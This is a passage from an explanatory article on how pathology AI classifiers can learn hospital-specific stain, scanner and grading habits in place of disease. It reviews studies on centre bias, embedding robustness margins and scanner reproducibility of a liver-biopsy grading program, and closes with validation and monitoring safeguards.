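If the developer retrains the classifier on hospital B's labels, its score at B rises to 100%, but the classifier will miss 80 of the 180 biopsies that hospital A's pathologists call atrophic. Neither score shows which cut-off is better for patients.

The problem is more serious when scorers depart from their own scale. The outside pathologists in the Columbia study called six of 22 IIIa biopsies normal. A classifier that recognised all 22 would appear to have raised six false alarms if it were scored against those pathologists' labels. A classifier trained on such labels might miss the same six and get a perfect score. Community and university hospitals in that study also differed widely in how well they agreed with the specialist, so a good score against one hospital's labels may not carry over to another.

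A high score at a new hospital can also mislead if pathologists at both hospitals share a grading habit. Jaeckle and colleagues' result in Edinburgh is therefore better evidence about how the classifier handles unfamiliar images than about how accurately it grades, since pathologists in one country may well have learned the same habits.

Developers can tell whether errors come from the images or from grading habits by having scorers from each hospital grade the other's slides. In the PANDA challenge, this check suggested that the images caused the programs' extra false alarms on the American slides.

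### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

Stain differences do the most harm when they correlate with the labels. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, give the example of one hospital that contributes mostly malignant slides and another mostly benign ones. A classifier can then lower its training loss by recognising the hospital's stain or scanner, which may be easier than recognising cancer.

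In Jaeckle and colleagues' 2026 training data, Heartlands Hospital supplied most of the coeliac patients but few of the normal ones, so a classifier could have learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. A program that ignored the tissue and labelled every Heartlands patient coeliac and everyone else normal would correctly label 66% of the coeliac patients and 91% of the normal ones. It would do about as well on held-back patients from the same five hospitals. The actual classifier did well on children at two other hospitals, which suggests that it did not rely on this shortcut.

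Grading habits can create the same link between hospital and label even when the hospitals have identical patients. Suppose two hospitals, A and B, use different stains and each contribute 500 biopsies that look equally borderline. Scorers at A grade 70% of them IIIa and 30% IIIb, and scorers at B do the reverse. If a classifier ignores the stain, its best output is 0.5 for each grade, with an average penalty of 0.69. One that uses the stain can output 0.7 for IIIa on A's slides and 0.3 on B's, which lowers the average penalty to 0.61. Training therefore pushes the classifier to use the stain to identify which hospital graded the slide. At a third hospital whose stain resembles A's, it will grade as A's scorers do.

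### Varying the link on purpose

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, measured how much damage the link between hospital and diagnosis can do. They used four sets of slides, each from two hospitals and each with a yes-or-no task: benign or malignant skin tumours, lymph nodes with or without breast cancer, two types of breast cancer, and two types of lung cancer. They kept the number of training slides fixed and changed how strongly the diagnosis went with the hospital, as measured by Cramér's V:

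V = √(χ² ÷ (M × s))

Here M is the number of training slides, and χ² measures how far the number of slides with each combination of diagnosis and hospital is from the number expected if diagnosis and hospital were unrelated. The variable s is one less than the number of diagnoses or the number of hospitals, whichever is smaller, so it is 1 here. With two hospitals of equal size and two equally common diagnoses, a V of 0.5 means that 75% of one hospital's slides and 25% of the other's are malignant. At a V of 1, every malignant slide comes from one hospital and every benign slide from the other. Comparing Heartlands with the other four hospitals in the coeliac data gives a V of about 0.52.

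The researchers trained classifiers at V = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They always tested them on slides in which diagnosis and hospital were unrelated, so a classifier that had learned only the hospital would have a balanced accuracy of 50%. They repeated each setting with ten random training samples in each of five test splits. The classifiers took their input from six foundation models, which the researchers did not retrain, and combined the patches with ABMIL or TransMIL.

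Balanced accuracy fell as V rose, across models and datasets. The researchers summarised each decline as the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against V. The table gives this area averaged over the four tasks, before and after a correction called ComBat.

| Foundation model | ABMIL | ABMIL with ComBat | TransMIL | TransMIL with ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 85.0 | 84.0 | 81.4 | 81.7 |
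| KEEP | 76.5 | 74.4 | 78.8 | 77.6 |
| Virchow2 | 72.2 | 70.6 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| UNI2 | 71.9 | 70.7 | 70.3 | 69.8 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 67.7 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| Kaiko | 67.3 | 67.1 | 65.3 | 66.0 |

The score combines accuracy and robustness, so a classifier that stays at 70% throughout gets the same 70 as one that falls steadily from 90% to 50%. Results also vary widely between tasks, which is lost in the averages. CONCH and KEEP, which were trained on images paired with text, scored between 86 and 91 on the breast cancer types, while the other four models scored between 59 and 67. On the lymph nodes, KEEP scored only 55 with ABMIL and 58 with TransMIL, not far above guessing.

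ComBat, a method from research on gene activity, estimates the typical shift and spread that each hospital adds to the numbers in an embedding, then removes them. It lowered the score in 34 of the 48 combinations of model, classifier and task and raised it in 14, for an average change of −0.63 points. Nine of the 14 gains, including the largest (7.8 points), were on the lymph nodes. On the breast cancer types, it lowered 11 of 12 scores, once by 8.5 points.

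One likely reason is that the correction removes some of the differences caused by disease along with those caused by the hospital. If every malignant slide comes from hospital A and every benign one from hospital B, the average difference between the hospitals' slides reflects both staining and cancer, and no calculation on those slides alone can separate the two effects. Collecting benign and malignant slides from both hospitals avoids the problem.

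The experiment covered only two hospitals and two diagnoses at a time, and the training sets were small. The rarer breast cancer type had 39 slides, so a training set that drew this type from a single hospital could contain at most 21. The researchers also did not change the diagnoses, so the experiment does not test different grading habits.

### How strongly the hospital marks an image

Grisi and colleagues looked at the embeddings themselves. For each image, they found the five most similar images of the same tissue type from other hospitals, and the five most similar images of a different tissue type from the same hospital. If the average distance to the first group is dT and to the second is dH, the image's margin is

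Margin = (dH − dT) ÷ (dH + dT)

A positive margin means that images of the same tissue lie closer together than images from the same hospital. With dT = 0.2 and dH = 0.3, the margin is 0.2. The researchers excluded patches from the same slide because they would have been close for trivial reasons.

One study tested 20 patch models on 20,400 patches of lymph node, labelled tumour or normal. A nearest-neighbour test recovered the tissue type with a balanced accuracy of 93% to 99%, and the hospital with 91% to 100%. The models' median margins ranged from −0.44 to 0.20, and 13 of the 20 were positive. Virchow2 and CONCH shared the highest median, but Virchow2 still had a margin of zero or below on 12.9% of patches, compared with 99.3% for Hibou-L, the weakest model.

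When the researchers linked tissue type to hospital in the training data, as Carretero and colleagues had done, models with higher margins lost less accuracy (rank correlation 0.88 to 0.93 on hospitals that had supplied training data and 0.64 to 0.85 on new ones). But the hospital was also harder to predict from the embeddings of models with higher margins (rank correlation −0.94), so a developer choosing between models could learn nearly as much by trying to predict the hospital. The margin's advantage is that it identifies individual images at risk.

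Grisi and colleagues also tested four models that summarise whole slides, using 1,000 prostate biopsies from two hospitals. Only one, PRISM, had a positive median margin. On a larger set of 3,000 biopsies with six grades, all four were negative, between −0.47 and −0.09. The researchers caution that the two sets differed in other ways, so the finer grades may not be the cause. Finer grades are a plausible cause, though, because the difference in tissue between neighbouring grades can easily be smaller than a difference in stain. Grading habits could also lower the margin. If one hospital writes grade 3 where the other writes grade 2, biopsies with the same recorded grade will look different, and the calculation will count this as an effect of the hospital.

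### Differences between slides from one hospital

Even slides from a single laboratory have some features that distinguish them from one another. For PANDA-PLUS-Bench, Ebbert and Della Corte chose nine prostate slides from nine patients, all from the Dutch hospital in PANDA, and cut them into 2,770 patches labelled benign or Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5. They then classified each patch by the most common label among its five nearest neighbours in the embeddings of seven foundation models.

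Accuracy was 72% to 80% when the neighbours came from the same slide and 47% to 60% when they came from the other eight slides, a drop of 20 to 27 percentage points for each model. The embeddings also predicted the source slide, out of nine, for 81% to 90% of patches, against 11% by chance.

The drop overstates the effect of stain and scanning, because the slides also differ in their mix of patterns and patients' tissue differs for biological reasons. A program that always answered with each slide's most common pattern would average 55%, while one that always answered "pattern 4", the most common overall, would average 46%, so differences in pattern mix could account for about nine points of the drop. The weakest models, at 47%, did barely better than always answering "pattern 4" without looking at the image.

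HistoEncoder, the only model trained specifically on prostate tissue, had the highest accuracy on unseen slides (59.7%), and its slides were also the most recognisable (90.3%). A model can therefore strongly encode slide identity and still grade better than the others. HistoEncoder also used larger patches than the other models, which may account for part of its lead.

Converting the images to greyscale did not stop the embeddings from identifying the slide, and accuracy on unseen slides fell by 0.5 to 4 points. Ebbert and Della Corte conclude that texture, image compression and structure also reveal which slide an image came from, and that changing the images after a foundation model has been trained cannot undo what it learned. Their test used slides from one hospital, so it cannot measure how much worse the problem is between hospitals.

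### Scanning the same liver biopsies again

PathAI tested how changes in scanning alone affect AIM-MASH's grades. *AI-Based Histologic Measurement of NASH (AIM-NASH)* (2023), the company's submission to the European regulator, describes 150 biopsies scanned on three days with one machine and at three sites with three machines. The program gave identical grades when PathAI ran it five times on the same image, so any mismatch came from the scans. The table compares these results with the agreement between pathologists in the same study. Its last two columns give weighted kappa against the expert panels on about 600 biopsies.

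| Feature | Program, same machine on three days | Program, three sites | Pairs of pathologists | Program v. panel (kappa) | Single pathologists v. panel (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 93% | 86% | 70% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Inflammation | 96% | 85% | 45% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Ballooning | 96% | 91% | 56% | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Scarring | 93% | 87% | 62% | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Across sites, only ballooning was clearly above the company's 85% target, even though the conditions were favourable. All three sites belonged to one laboratory company, Covance, and scanned the same glass slides with the same model of scanner. Hospitals that each cut and stained their own sections would probably get less consistent grades.

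A program, like a human scorer, can grade consistently and still be wrong. For inflammation, AIM-MASH gave the same grade from day to day on 96% of biopsies, but it agreed with the panel no better than a single pathologist did. Iyer and colleagues found a similar gap in their earlier tests, with a kappa of 1 between repeated runs and 0.62 to 0.74 against expert consensus. Sites that all use the program cannot find its errors by comparing their results.

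### Faded slides and the single scanner

Agreement on scarring across the three sites was 79% for slides from one drug trial, REGENERATE, compared with 89% and 100% for slides from two other trials. PathAI pointed out that many of the REGENERATE slides were several years old and had faded. The slides were stained with trichrome, which colours scar tissue. When the stain is pale, thin scars are presumably near the limit of what the program can detect, so a small difference between scanners can change the stage.

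The mix of stages may explain part of the gap. The trial with perfect agreement enrolled only patients with stage 4 scarring, the stage the program grades most consistently (97% agreement across all the slides). REGENERATE enrolled patients with milder scarring. The study had 61 slides from REGENERATE and 51 and 27 from the other two trials, too few to separate the effect of fading from that of the mix of stages.

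The European Medicines Agency limited its qualification to the Aperio AT2 because PathAI had validated the program only on scans from that scanner. Other scanners may record colours, compress images and store them differently. The agency advised PathAI to examine these properties, along with the quality of the glass slides, when it validates further scanners. The findings from PANDA-PLUS-Bench support this caution, since Ebbert and Della Corte thought compression was one of the things that could identify a slide. A drug company that uses a different scanner cannot assume that the published agreement figures still apply.

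### Practical safeguards

An external test is more informative if each slide has a label from the local scorers and another from scorers at a different hospital, preferably several. If a classifier matches the visiting scorers but not the local ones, grading habits are the likely cause. A developer can also test each possible cause separately:

| Test | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| Both hospitals scan the same glass slides | An effect of the scanner |
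| Both laboratories cut and stain sections from the same tissue blocks | An effect of preparation |
| One panel grades random samples from both hospitals | A different mix of grades |
| Scorers from both hospitals grade the same slides | Different grading habits |

The last test needs a fair number of slides, and the direction of the disagreements matters more than their total. Suppose local scorers give the higher grade on eight of 50 shared slides and the lower grade on two. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so it is weak evidence of a difference in grading habits. The same proportions in 200 slides, 32 against eight, would almost never arise by chance. The set should include many borderline biopsies, where grading habits show most, and some properly recut ones with measured villus-to-crypt ratios, in case both hospitals make the same mistake.

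If the habits differ, adjusting the classifier to match the local labels may make it repeat local errors. Correcting for the local frequency of each grade carries the same risk, because a hospital that records mild atrophy as normal underreports it. During training, a developer can estimate a correction for each hospital's scorers and leave it out of the finished classifier, as PathAI did for individual pathologists. This works only if the hospitals have graded some of the same slides or have similar patients. Otherwise the developer cannot tell whether higher grades come from stricter scorers or sicker patients.

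Stain normalisation takes little effort and is worth doing, but the evidence suggests that it is insufficient. Carretero and colleagues deliberately left it out, so their classifiers might have performed better at other hospitals with it. Ebbert and Della Corte cite a comparison of 20 foundation models in which stain normalisation, even combined with a correction of the embeddings, did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between hospitals. Developers get more protection from collecting examples of every grade at every hospital and from holding out whole hospitals during validation.

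Monitoring has to continue after release. The European Medicines Agency warns that the performance of AI programs can decline as patients, scanners and procedures change, and that developers usually cannot predict how fast. PathAI plans to compare AIM-MASH with expert consensus on new trial biopsies, watch for changes in the patient population, and track how often pathologists disagree with the program by one or two points. The comparison with consensus is the stronger check, because the program's scores could sway pathologists and keep disagreement low even as its accuracy declined.

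The agency, which has no procedure for amending a qualification, was also concerned that small changes to the program might add up.

A hospital can monitor its equipment by rescanning a fixed set of slides after each repair or software update and checking whether the classifier's grades change. Stain fades over time, as it did on the REGENERATE slides, so the hospital should also keep the original digital images and regrade them. If the grades of the stored images change, the software is the likely cause, but if only the new scans are graded differently, the cause is probably the scanner or the fading stain.
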